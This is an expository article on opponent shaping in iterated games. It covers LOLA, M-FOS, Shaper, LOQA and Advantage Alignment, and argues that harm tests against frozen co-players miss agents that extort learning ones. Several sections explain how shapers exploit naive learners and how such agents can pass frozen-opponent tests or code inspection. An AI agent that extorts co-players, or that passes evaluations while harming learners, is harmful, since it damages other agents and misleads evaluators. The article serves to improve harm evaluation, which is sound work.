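# Measuring harm to co-players that learn, and why tests against frozen opponents miss it

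## Repeated games, learning agents and frozen opponents

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and at least one of them improves by trial and error. One agent's action can change another agent's payoff immediately and, if that other agent learns from the payoff, also change how it behaves later. Some agents choose their actions for this later effect, a practice researchers call opponent shaping.

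To test whether an agent harms other agents, an evaluator must choose which agents to place with it and whether those agents can learn. The *evaluated agent* is the agent being tested. A *co-player* is any other agent in the same environment. *Harm* is the co-player's payoff under a stated baseline minus its payoff with the evaluated agent.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard game for such questions is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the table looks like this, with the evaluated agent's payoff first:

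| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluated agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Evaluated agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives these payoffs as the most common in the literature and states two conditions for any prisoner's dilemma. First, a player must score most by defecting alone, then by mutual cooperation, then by mutual defection, and least by cooperating alone. Second, twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone (here 6 against 5), so that the players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking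 turns to exploit each other.

Research on learning agents often uses other payoffs. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) use negative payoffs, which can be read as years in prison. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) sets the payoff for mutual defection at zero. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), whose players are small language models, lowers the reward for defecting alone from 5 to 4. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), a player who cooperates loses 1/2 and its co-player gains 1.

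| Payoff to a player who… | cooperates with a cooperator | cooperates with a defector | defects on a cooperator | defects on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common values | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Foerster and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

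The bottom three rows are the same game in different units. Adding 2 to every prison payoff gives the next row, and halving that row gives the last. The top two rows are different games, because no change of units turns either into the other or into any of the bottom three. A loss of one point per round equals the whole gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prison table but only half the gap in each of the top two, so a reported loss means little without its payoff table.

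In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can be in. If a player remembers only the last round, its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. "Always defect" sets all five to zero. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

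A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the most it can get while the other player's policy stays the same. With the 3, 0, 5, 1 table, the best response to always-defect is to defect every round, which earns 1 per round instead of 0. If each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one before, the discount that Foerster and colleagues use, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate every round, which earns 3 per round. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns a weighted average of about 2.55 per round. Always defecting averages 1.16, because it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

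Players are in a *Nash equilibrium* when each player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium when played once, which is mutual defection. The same is true if both players know in advance which round will be the last, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains. If the game has no known end, there are infinitely many equilibria, including one where both players always defect and score 1 each, and one where both play tit-for-tat and score 3 each. Knowing that two agents have reached equilibrium therefore doesn't tell us whether either is doing well.

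### How a naive learner updates

Learning usually happens between games. An *episode* is one play of the repeated game, and a *trial* is a series of episodes across which a co-player learns. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, an episode has 20 rounds and a trial has five episodes. The co-player updates after each episode, while the shaper's weights change only when the trial ends. Other papers call an episode an "inner episode" and a trial, or a batch of trials, a "meta-episode".

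The simplest co-player that learns is a *naive learner*. It asks how its own average payoff would change if it cooperated slightly more or slightly less often in each situation, supposing that the other player's policy stays put. Then it takes a small step in the direction that pays. If θ¹ stands for the numbers that define player 1's policy, θ² for those of player 2, and V¹ for player 1's expected payoff, the step from one episode to the next is

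$$\theta^1_{i+1} = \theta^1_i + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1_i} V^1(\theta^1_i,\theta^2_i)$$

where δ is the step size and ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes of V¹ with respect to each number in θ¹. Where the players can calculate V¹ exactly, they can follow this formula to the letter. Larger agents estimate the slope from samples of play.

A naive learner accounts for its co-player's reactions but not for its co-player's learning. If the co-player plays tit-for-tat, V¹ includes the punishment that follows a defection, and the learner will find that cooperating is better for it. But the formula omits the change in θ² by the next time they play, which is partly due to what player 1 has just done. Meulemans and colleagues describe this difficulty as a moving environment. From one agent's viewpoint, the world keeps changing because the other agents in it are learning, and the agent's own actions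 feed the experience from which they learn.

Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection, and Wolfe and Plotkin offer an explanation. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Let r be the co-player's reciprocity, meaning its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. Each extra unit of cooperation loses the learner c and brings back b × r, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r exceeds c/b. In their table c/b is one half. If the co-player's two probabilities are independent random draws between 0 and 1, r exceeds one half only one time in eight, so the first learning steps usually reduce cooperation. A co-player that always defects has an r of zero, so a learner facing it loses c for each cooperation and gets nothing back. Once both players always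 defect, neither can raise its own payoff with a small change in strategy.

Experiments have also produced average payoffs at or near those of mutual defection. Over 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round in a game where mutual defection pays −2. The language models of Garcia Segura and colleagues averaged 1.00 each, exactly the payoff for mutual defection in their game.

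Naive learners sometimes learn to cooperate, depending on their learning rule and on the other learners. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. Under certain assumptions about starting values and settings, these agents learn a policy called Pavlov, which returns to cooperation after mutual defection. They do not learn it when one of the assumptions is dropped. Wolfe and Plotkin found sustained cooperation in a population of 2,500 selfish gradient learners with different step sizes, whereas a population with uniform step sizes collapsed into defection. Anyone who uses two naive learners as a baseline should first run that pair to measure the outcome.

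### Frozen, replayed and live co-players

A *frozen* co-player keeps one policy for the whole test, though it can still react within an episode. Tit-for-tat is frozen, and so is a trained neural network if the tester keeps its weights fixed and wipes its memory between episodes. A *replayed* co-player changes its policy on a recorded schedule. For example, a tester might save the successive policies of a learner that trained with another partner, then play them back in the same order against the evaluated agent. A *live learner* updates its behaviour from what happens in the test itself.

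The evaluated agent can influence a frozen or replayed co-player's moves within an episode, but not its behavior in later episodes. A replayed co-player will look as though it is learning, and an agent that copes badly with change may do badly with it, but nothing the agent does can alter the co-player's next policy. The agent can shape only a live learner, because only a live learner carries the effects of one episode into the next.

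An agent is frozen if it enters every episode with the same policy and no memory of earlier ones. It is adapting if anything carries over between episodes, whether in its weights or in a record that it reads, so an agent with fixed weights can still adapt. For example, the weights of Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper do not change during a trial, but its prompt contains a running count of the outcomes of all earlier rounds in the trial, so it can respond to a co-player that is changing.

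Outside the laboratory, agents can keep learning from their interactions, but slowly. Foerster and colleagues mention a fleet of autonomous cars whose operator periodically retrains the driving policy on data from the road. The cars are frozen on any given day, but how other road users treat them affects the next policy.

### Four tests and four questions

The evaluated agent can be fixed or adapting, and the co-player can be fixed or learning. This gives four possible tests, and a result from one does not answer the question another was designed for.

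| Evaluated agent | Co-player | What the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | What does each agent earn when these two policies meet? |
| Adapting | Fixed | How much can the evaluated agent learn to extract from this particular policy? |
| Fixed | Learning | What does a learner come to do, and to earn, beside this policy? |
| Adapting | Learning | What happens to a learner when the evaluated agent can respond to its learning? |

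Meulemans and colleagues show how much the third test can add. They trained pairs of agents to look many steps ahead into each other's learning. The two agents earned little from each other, which looks like ordinary mutual defection from the scores alone. The researchers then fixed one of the resulting policies and trained a randomly initialised naive learner against it. The policy pushed the learner into cooperating on unfair terms. This is extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012 in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The original two agents had scored low because both used extortion against each other.

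A fixed evaluated agent can do only limited damage to a competent learner. With the 3, 0, 5, 1 table, a co-player that always defects gets at least 1 in every round against any opponent, so a learner that has found its best response to a fixed policy cannot finish below 1, though it may drop below 1 while learning. An adapting agent has no such limit, because it can change its policy before the learner catches up. The shaper of Lu and colleagues, which chooses a new policy for each episode, played tit-for-tat until a naive learner was cooperative enough, then switched between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner took one gradient step at a time, so it was always responding to a policy the shaper had already replaced. The shaper averaged −0.51 per round and the learner averaged −2.14, in a table where constant defection guarantees at least −2.

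### An agent that passes the wrong test

A tester might want to know whether the language-model shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues harms its co-players. The payoffs are 3, 0, 4, 1, and the baseline is the 1.00 per round that a naive learner earns beside another naive learner. The tester first pairs the shaper with a co-player that always defects. That co-player gets 1 when the shaper defects and 4 when it cooperates, so its average cannot fall below the baseline, and measured harm is zero or less. Any agent would produce this result, so a fixed defector is about the least informative co-player the tester could pick.

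When the co-player is a naive learner that trains beside the shaper, the learner ends up earning 0.10 per round and the shaper 3.96. With these payoffs, that is possible only if the learner cooperates and the shaper defects in nearly every round. The harm is 0.90 per round, which is most of what the learner would have earned beside another naive learner.

Adding a fixed cooperator to the panel would catch the shaper defecting, but it would also flag an agent that always defects. That agent leaves the fixed cooperator with 0 per round but barely harms a learner relative to this baseline, because the learner soon defects too and gets 1.00 per round. Tests against frozen co-players can therefore miss an agent that does great damage to learners and flag one that does them almost no harm.

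The 0.10 and the 3.96 come from matches held after training, in which each trained pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. These matches exposed the loss because the co-player had learned alongside the shaper. This matters for anyone repeating the experiment, because a copy of the co-player saved before training would have had no chance to learn the behaviour that led to such a large loss.

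## How one agent steers another agent's learning

A naive learner updates its policy in the direction that raises its payoff against its co-player's current policy. That direction depends partly on the co-player, so a co-player that can predict the learner's next update can also influence it. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues based a learning rule on this idea, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Most later methods either fix problems with LOLA or find another way to influence a co-player's learning.

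### LOLA looks one update ahead

As player 1, a naive learner climbs V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected payoff if θ² stays where it is. A LOLA agent climbs a different function:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$$

This is player 1's payoff after player 2 has made its next update, Δθ². LOLA treats player 2 as a naive learner with step size η, which gives

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

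Player 2's payoff V² depends on what player 1 does, so player 2's learning update Δθ² depends on player 1's policy parameters θ¹. Player 1 can therefore change that update by changing its own policy.

If the update is small, a first-order expansion splits the new objective into two parts:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

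The first part is player 1's ordinary payoff. The second part multiplies each change player 2 is about to make by the amount player 1 gains per unit of that change, then adds up the results. It is large when player 2's learning is about to raise player 1's payoff by a lot.

To get the learning rule, Foerster and colleagues take the slope of this expression with respect to θ¹:

$$\theta^1_{i+1}=\theta^1_i+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

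Without the last term this is the naive learner's step. In the last term, ∇θ¹∇θ²V² is a table of second derivatives. It records how each small change in player 1's policy would tilt the slope that player 2 is about to follow. The factor in front of it weights each tilt by its value to player 1. (A full differentiation produces one more term, because ∇θ²V¹ also depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues drop it and some later versions restore it.)

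A small example shows what the shaping term rewards. Take Wolfe and Plotkin's payoffs, where cooperating costs a player 1/2 and gives the other player 1. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability y regardless of what has happened. Player 1 cooperates with probability q after player 2 defects and q + r after player 2 cooperates, so r is player 1's reciprocity. In a long game player 1 cooperates in a fraction q + ry of the rounds, and the average payoffs per round are

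$$V^1 = y-\tfrac12(q+ry),\qquad V^2=(q+ry)-\tfrac12 y$$

If player 1 is a naive learner, cooperating only lowers its payoff. Its payoff changes at a rate of −1/2 as q rises and −y/2 as r rises, so it lowers both. The slope of player 2's payoff is r − 1/2, which is negative when r is below 1/2, so player 2 soon learns to defect as well.

LOLA adds a shaping term of η(1 − r/2) to the slope for r, because raising r increases player 2's slope one for one and each extra unit of y is worth 1 − r/2 to player 1. At r = 0 and y = 1/2, the ordinary slope is −1/4 and the shaping term is η, so player 1 becomes more reciprocal if η is above 1/4. The shaping term for q is zero because unconditional cooperation doesn't affect which way player 2 learns, so LOLA gives player 1 no reason to increase q.

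The example also suggests that LOLA will do little if it assumes its co-player learns slowly. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) found this when it compared several such methods on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. With an assumed step size of 0.03, all of them, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection.

With a larger step size, two LOLA agents that train together usually learn something close to tit-for-tat. In Foerster and colleagues' game, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round. The probability that they played tit-for-tat at the end of training was 81%, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners.

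### What LOLA must know about the co-player

A LOLA agent needs the co-player's payoff function, current policy parameters, learning rule and step size to compute the shaping term exactly. A researcher who runs both agents in one program has all of these, but a deployed agent facing an unfamiliar co-player would have almost none.

Foerster and colleagues relax some of these requirements. When the agents cannot calculate the payoffs exactly, they play a large batch of episodes and use it to estimate the slopes and second derivatives. When player 1 cannot see θ², it fits a model to player 2's observed actions and uses the model's parameters instead.

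They tried the fitted model in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Greedy agents take every coin and average zero points. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and pairs with fitted models about 60%. With a fitted model, player 1 no longer needs access to the co-player's parameters, but the pair cooperates less reliably, and player 1 still has to know the co-player's rewards and assume that the co-player learns naively.

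### LOLA's faults and their repairs

A *fixed point* of a game is a set of policies at which every player's own slope is zero, so naive learners that reach one stay there. LOLA agents may leave, because the shaping term need not be zero at a fixed point. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrate this with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. The riders pedal with forces x and y and want to minimise the losses

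$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their efforts fail to cancel out. The stable fixed points are all the combinations of efforts x and y with x + y = 1. Two LOLA riders each push harder than this because each predicts that the other will ease off in response. With a step size of 0.1, Letcher and colleagues' version of the LOLA formula settles at x + y = 4/3. Each rider's loss is then 0.44 higher than if both had been naive learners with the same start. Letcher and colleagues call this "arrogant" behaviour and prove that in this game LOLA can settle only at points that are worse for both riders, whatever the step size.

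An older rule, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, avoids the problem. A LookAhead agent also predicts the co-player's next update, but assumes its own choice cannot alter that update. This amounts to deleting the shaping term, and LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues' own method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), adds a fraction p of the shaping term to LookAhead. It recalculates p at every step, lowering it when shaping would work against LookAhead's direction and shrinking it towards zero as the players' gradients approach zero. They prove that SOS converges to stable fixed points when it starts close enough to them, and in their experiments it finds tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA does.

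If an SOS agent and its co-player begin a test at a fixed point, p is zero and neither agent's policy will change. A tester who starts with a pair that has already settled into mutual defection could therefore conclude that the agent does not shape its co-player's learning, even though it would have done so from almost any other starting point.

LOLA also models its co-player incorrectly whenever that co-player is not a naive learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly treats the other as naive. One possible remedy is a second-order agent that expects a LOLA co-player, then a third-order agent that expects a second-order one, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tried a second-order agent in their prisoner's dilemma. Against a LOLA agent, it scored −1.17 per round, worse than the −1.04 an ordinary LOLA agent would have scored. Willi and colleagues show that the sequence may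 also never converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted update roughly doubles with each order.

Willi and colleagues' alternative, Consistent LOLA (COLA), trains two neural networks to output the players' updates. Training continues until each update is the one a LOLA agent would make if it correctly predicted the other player's update. COLA converges at some step sizes where LOLA diverges, but it needs full knowledge of both players' payoffs and parameters.

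Willi and colleagues proved that agents can miss every stable fixed point of the tandem game even when they predict each other correctly. Researchers had suspected that LOLA missed fixed points because it falsely assumed a naive co-player. Instead, the overshoot seems to come from the agents shaping each other, so we should not expect better modelling of co-players to remove it.

Another weakness is that LOLA's result depends on how a program stores a policy. Many different sets of weights can make a neural network behave in exactly the same way, and LOLA follows slopes with respect to the weights. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) applied one LOLA update to each of two networks with identical behaviour but different weights, and got clearly different policies. They also rewrote the five-number policy of the iterated prisoner's dilemma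 in new coordinates, which leaves the set of possible policies unchanged. LOLA always found tit-for-tat in the original coordinates (once they had tuned its settings) but never in the new ones.

The problem gets worse when player 1 has to fit a model to the co-player's actions. Player 1 can learn how the co-player behaves by observing it, but different weights can produce the same behaviour, so LOLA's update depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

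Zhao and colleagues' method, POLA, measures changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. Player 1 looks for a new policy θ̃¹ that minimises

$$L^1\big(\tilde\theta^1,\ \theta^{2\prime}(\tilde\theta^1)\big)+\beta\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\tilde\theta^1}\big)$$

Here L¹ is player 1's loss, the negative of its payoff, and θ²′ is the policy that player 1 expects the co-player to adopt in response. D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Player 1 predicts θ²′ by solving the same kind of problem from the co-player's side. An exact solution would not depend on how the policies are parameterized, but it is usually infeasible to compute, so POLA approximates it with many small gradient steps and many simulated games.

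The approximation works fairly well. When the policies were networks that could read the whole history of the game, pairs of POLA agents nearly always cooperated, while pairs of LOLA agents often learned to defect every round. POLA agents also defected against a fixed defector, so they had not simply learned to always cooperate. Results in this game were similar when the agents used fitted models of their co-players.

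A single negative result is not reliable evidence that a LOLA agent can't shape its co-players' learning. The agent may fail with one co-player and succeed with another that plays identically but has different weights.

### M-FOS treats each episode as one move

LOLA and its corrected versions look only one or a few updates ahead, and they need a formula for how the co-player learns. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), by Lu and colleagues, removes both restrictions by treating the whole learning process as a second game, the *meta-game*, played on top of the original game.

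| | Ordinary game | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One round | One episode |
| State | What both players did last round | The policies both players used last episode |
| Action | Cooperate or defect | A complete policy for the next episode |
| Reward | Payoff for the round | Total payoff for the episode |
| Length | One episode | One trial |

A *meta-policy* chooses the shaper's action in the meta-game. It takes in the last episode's policies and puts out the policy that the shaper will use next. Training it works like this:

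1. Give both players new starting policies.
2. Play an episode.
3. Let the co-player update by its own learning rule, and let the meta-policy choose the shaper's next policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trial ends, which takes 100 episodes in the matrix games (games defined by a payoff table) and 16 in the Coin Game.
5. Adjust the meta-policy to raise the shaper's total payoff over a trial, then go back to step 1.

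The co-player's learning rule enters only at step 3, where it helps determine the meta-game's next state. The shaper learns by trial and error how the co-player responds, as it would with any other environment, so it never has to differentiate the co-player's update. Lu and colleagues could therefore use general-purpose optimisers for step 5. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a policy moves at each update. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best.

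M-FOS can plan further ahead because step 5 counts the payoff of the whole trial. Giving up points in one episode is worthwhile if it makes the co-player easier to exploit later. The shaper in the previous section had learned such a plan, playing tit-for-tat before it exploited a naive learner. A LOLA agent has no reason to make this sacrifice, because the reward arrives many updates later.

M-FOS needs more than the term "model-free" may suggest, however. In the matrix games, the meta-policy receives the co-player's exact probabilities of cooperating. It has to work from records of play only in the Coin Game. Training also requires fresh co-players that learn from scratch in each trial, so a developer doesn't have to know the learning rule but must be able to run it, or something like it, a great many times. Lu and colleagues trained a new shaper for each kind of opponent, so their results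 don't show how well a shaper trained on one kind of learner would do against another.

### Shaper keeps everything in one memory

For the Coin Game, M-FOS uses two networks. One summarises the last episode as a list of numbers, which the other takes as input while playing the next episode. To work out what each network is for, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, distinguish *history*, what has happened so far in the current episode, from *context*, what has happened across the trial. An agent needs history to punish a defection two moves ago, and context to notice that the co-player is becoming more cooperative from one episode to the next or has stopped learning.

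Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, handles both with a single recurrent network, whose internal memory changes after every move. The memory carries over between episodes and resets only when the trial ends. The network's weights change only between trials. The co-player instead starts each episode with an empty memory but with weights it has just updated.

A co-player often learns from many games played in parallel, but each copy of Shaper's memory follows only one of them. Shaper therefore blends the copies, so that each also carries information about the other games that will affect the co-player's next update. In Khan and colleagues' matrix games, blending made little difference to Shaper, although it helped M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma.

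Like the language-model shaper in the previous section, Shaper can keep shaping while its weights are frozen. But if the test software clears Shaper's memory after every episode, as many programs do by default, the test measures an agent that cannot follow its co-player's learning.

### Steering through the co-player's action values

Two more recent methods avoid both LOLA's second derivatives and the long trials of M-FOS. They rely on an assumption about how the co-player chooses its actions. An *action value*, written Q, is the total payoff that a player can expect if it takes a given action now and then carries on with its usual policy. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that the co-player prefers actions with higher values, according to the formula

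$$\pi^2(b\mid s)\approx\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

where s is the situation and b the action. If cooperating and defecting have equal values, this co-player cooperates half the time. If cooperating is worth one point more, it cooperates 73% of the time.

Player 1's policy affects the co-player's action values. If player 1 defects more often after the co-player defects, the value of defecting falls and the co-player will defect less. Cooperating more often after the co-player cooperates raises the value of cooperating. A LOQA agent estimates these effects from ordinary play, adds them to its own learning step, and learns something like tit-for-tat. It needs the co-player's action values or an estimate of them, but it doesn't need to simulate the co-player's update. In the Coin Game, LOQA finished training in two hours on one graphics processor, while POLA took eight.

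Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the same assumption and reduce shaping to a change in one quantity. An action's *advantage*, A, is how much better it is than the player's average prospects in that situation. Standard reinforcement learning makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. Advantage Alignment does the same with a modified advantage:

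$$A^{*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, t is the current step, γ is the discount and β sets the strength of the shaping. When things have recently gone better than usual for player 1, the sum in brackets is positive and player 1 becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the co-player. When they have gone worse, the sum is negative and player 1 becomes more likely to take actions that hurt the co-player. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma this again produces a policy close to tit-for-tat.

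Duque and colleagues prove that the shaping terms of LOLA and LOQA can also be written as products of the two players' advantages, with different weights. The proof for LOLA needs a special assumption about how the co-player's policy is stored. They prove too that the term Advantage Alignment adds vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so the method will not push agents away from one.

The formula needs only an estimate of the co-player's advantage and is easy to add to PPO, so researchers have used it in larger environments. The 2025 version of the paper applies it to a bargaining game and to Commons Harvest Open, in which seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In Commons Harvest Open, five copies of the trained agent played with two agents that over-harvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, the best Advantage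 Alignment agent scored 1.63 and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. These scores measure what the evaluated agents earned once the policies were fixed. They are good evidence that Advantage Alignment agents can look after a shared resource, but they don't measure what happens to a co-player that learns beside them.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, February 2026) applies the method to economics. In its simulation, five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate damage, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The original simulation was barely a social dilemma, so the researchers made each dollar of spending 70 times as effective. Companies and investors trained with Advantage Alignment then ended with more total wealth than those trained with PPO, even when the PPO investors got an extra reward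 for backing greener companies.

The study also offers an explanation for why the method so often finds cooperation. Early in training, an agent's estimate of its prospects lags behind its improving play, so it keeps doing better than it expects. The sum in brackets is then positive on average, so the formula adds a share of everyone else's advantage to the agent's own, and the agents behave as if they were partly rewarded for each other's success. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may have escaped mutual defection. However, all the companies in this experiment shared one set of parameters, and so did all the investors. An independent learner among them might fare quite differently.

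### Shaping can help or harm the co-player

These methods don't determine how the players divide the gains. LOLA's shaping term rewards player 1 for moving the co-player towards policies that benefit player 1, and it uses the co-player's own payoff only to predict how the co-player will change its policy.

In the earlier example, player 2 learns to cooperate whenever player 1's reciprocity r is above 1/2, so player 1 can choose from a range of values. Suppose player 2 has learned to cooperate every round, and player 1 never cooperates after a defection (q = 0). If r is 1, player 1 plays tit-for-tat and each player earns 0.5 per round. If r is 0.6, player 1 earns 0.7 and player 2 earns 0.1, yet player 2 still does better by cooperating than by defecting. The first outcome is fair and the second is extortion, but player 1 reaches both by rewarding cooperation.

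Experiments show the same range. Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA agents and naive learners in every combination, again with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Pair | First agent's payoff per round | Second agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

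A naive learner paired with a LOLA agent earns 0.45 more per round than it would with another naive learner, so the harm relative to that baseline is negative, even though the LOLA agent does better than its partner, which might look like exploitation. In the same game, M-FOS left a naive learner 0.16 worse off than that baseline, although two M-FOS agents that trained together ended up near tit-for-tat. Shaper left naive learners much better off in one grid game and much worse off in another.

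Small technical details can matter as much as the choice of method. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves. If neither swerves, they crash and both lose heavily. Willi and colleagues found that LOLA agents crash if they use the first-order expansion to estimate the payoff after the co-player's update, and swerve if they calculate it exactly.

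An evaluator who discovers that an agent uses LOLA has therefore learned very little about whether its co-players will suffer. The only way to find out is to let co-players learn beside the agent and measure their rewards. An evaluator who inspects only the algorithm can also miss a shaper. M-FOS with PPO, for example, applies an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm to a long trial, and its code need not contain any term for the co-player's learning. Any agent could pick up shaping in the same way if its training rewards it for results across many episodes and its co-players learn between episodes, even if its developers didn't intend it.

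## The same agent scored against frozen and learning co-players

An evaluated agent with a fixed policy can still score very differently against frozen and learning co-players. Press and Dyson's extortion strategy is a good example because we can work out its payoffs by hand. With payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, one version of it cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after only the co-player defects, 7/26 after only the extortioner defects, and 0 after both defect.

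### Extortion fixes the ratio of the gains

Let a player's surplus be its average payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Over a long match, the extortioner's surplus is three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does:

$$s_X-1=3\,(s_Y-1)$$

Here s_X is the extortioner's average payoff per round and s_Y is the co-player's. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, which is why they call such strategies zero-determinant (ZD) strategies. The table below helps give a shorter proof. Its third column compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating next with its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

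| Last round (extortioner, co-player) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change | Extortioner's surplus | Co-player's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × co-player's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

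Over a long match, the changes average zero because the extortioner's rate of cooperation is the same whether we start counting at the first round or the second. The last column is always 26 times the change, so it also averages zero. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the co-player's.

This argument holds for any co-player policy. Press and Dyson also show that a co-player cannot escape the relation with a longer memory or by switching strategies quickly. It can only choose where on the line the two scores fall. The number 3 is the extortion factor, which varies across strategies in the family. Tit-for-tat belongs to the family and has a factor of 1, which makes the two scores equal.

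### Cooperation pays the co-player, and pays the extortioner more

Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability y regardless of what has happened, and let x be the extortioner's long-run rate of cooperation. The table of probabilities gives

$$x=\tfrac{11}{13}xy+\tfrac12x(1-y)+\tfrac{7}{26}(1-x)y,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{7y}{13-2y}$$

and the co-player's average payoff is

$$s_Y=3xy+5x(1-y)+(1-x)(1-y)=1+\frac{5y(3-y)}{13-2y}$$

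| Co-player's chance of cooperating | Extortioner's rate of cooperation | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The co-player's payoff rises as y goes from 0 to 1, so a naive learner that adjusts only y will keep moving towards full cooperation. With a step size of 0.1, it goes from always defecting to always cooperating in twelve updates. Over those updates, its payoff per round rises by 0.91 and the extortioner's rises by 2.73.

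A learner can gain by leaving mutual defection, even though the extortioner always answers mutual defection with another defection. Cooperating once lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in that round, and the extortioner then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If the learner has gone back to defecting, the extortioner cooperates again with probability 1/2 after each cooperative move. The learner therefore receives 7/13 of a cooperative move on average, and each full move adds 4 to a defecting player's payoff. The average return is 28/13, which leaves a net gain of 15/13 after subtracting the initial loss. This is also the slope that Press and Dyson calculate for a learner that starts by always defecting.

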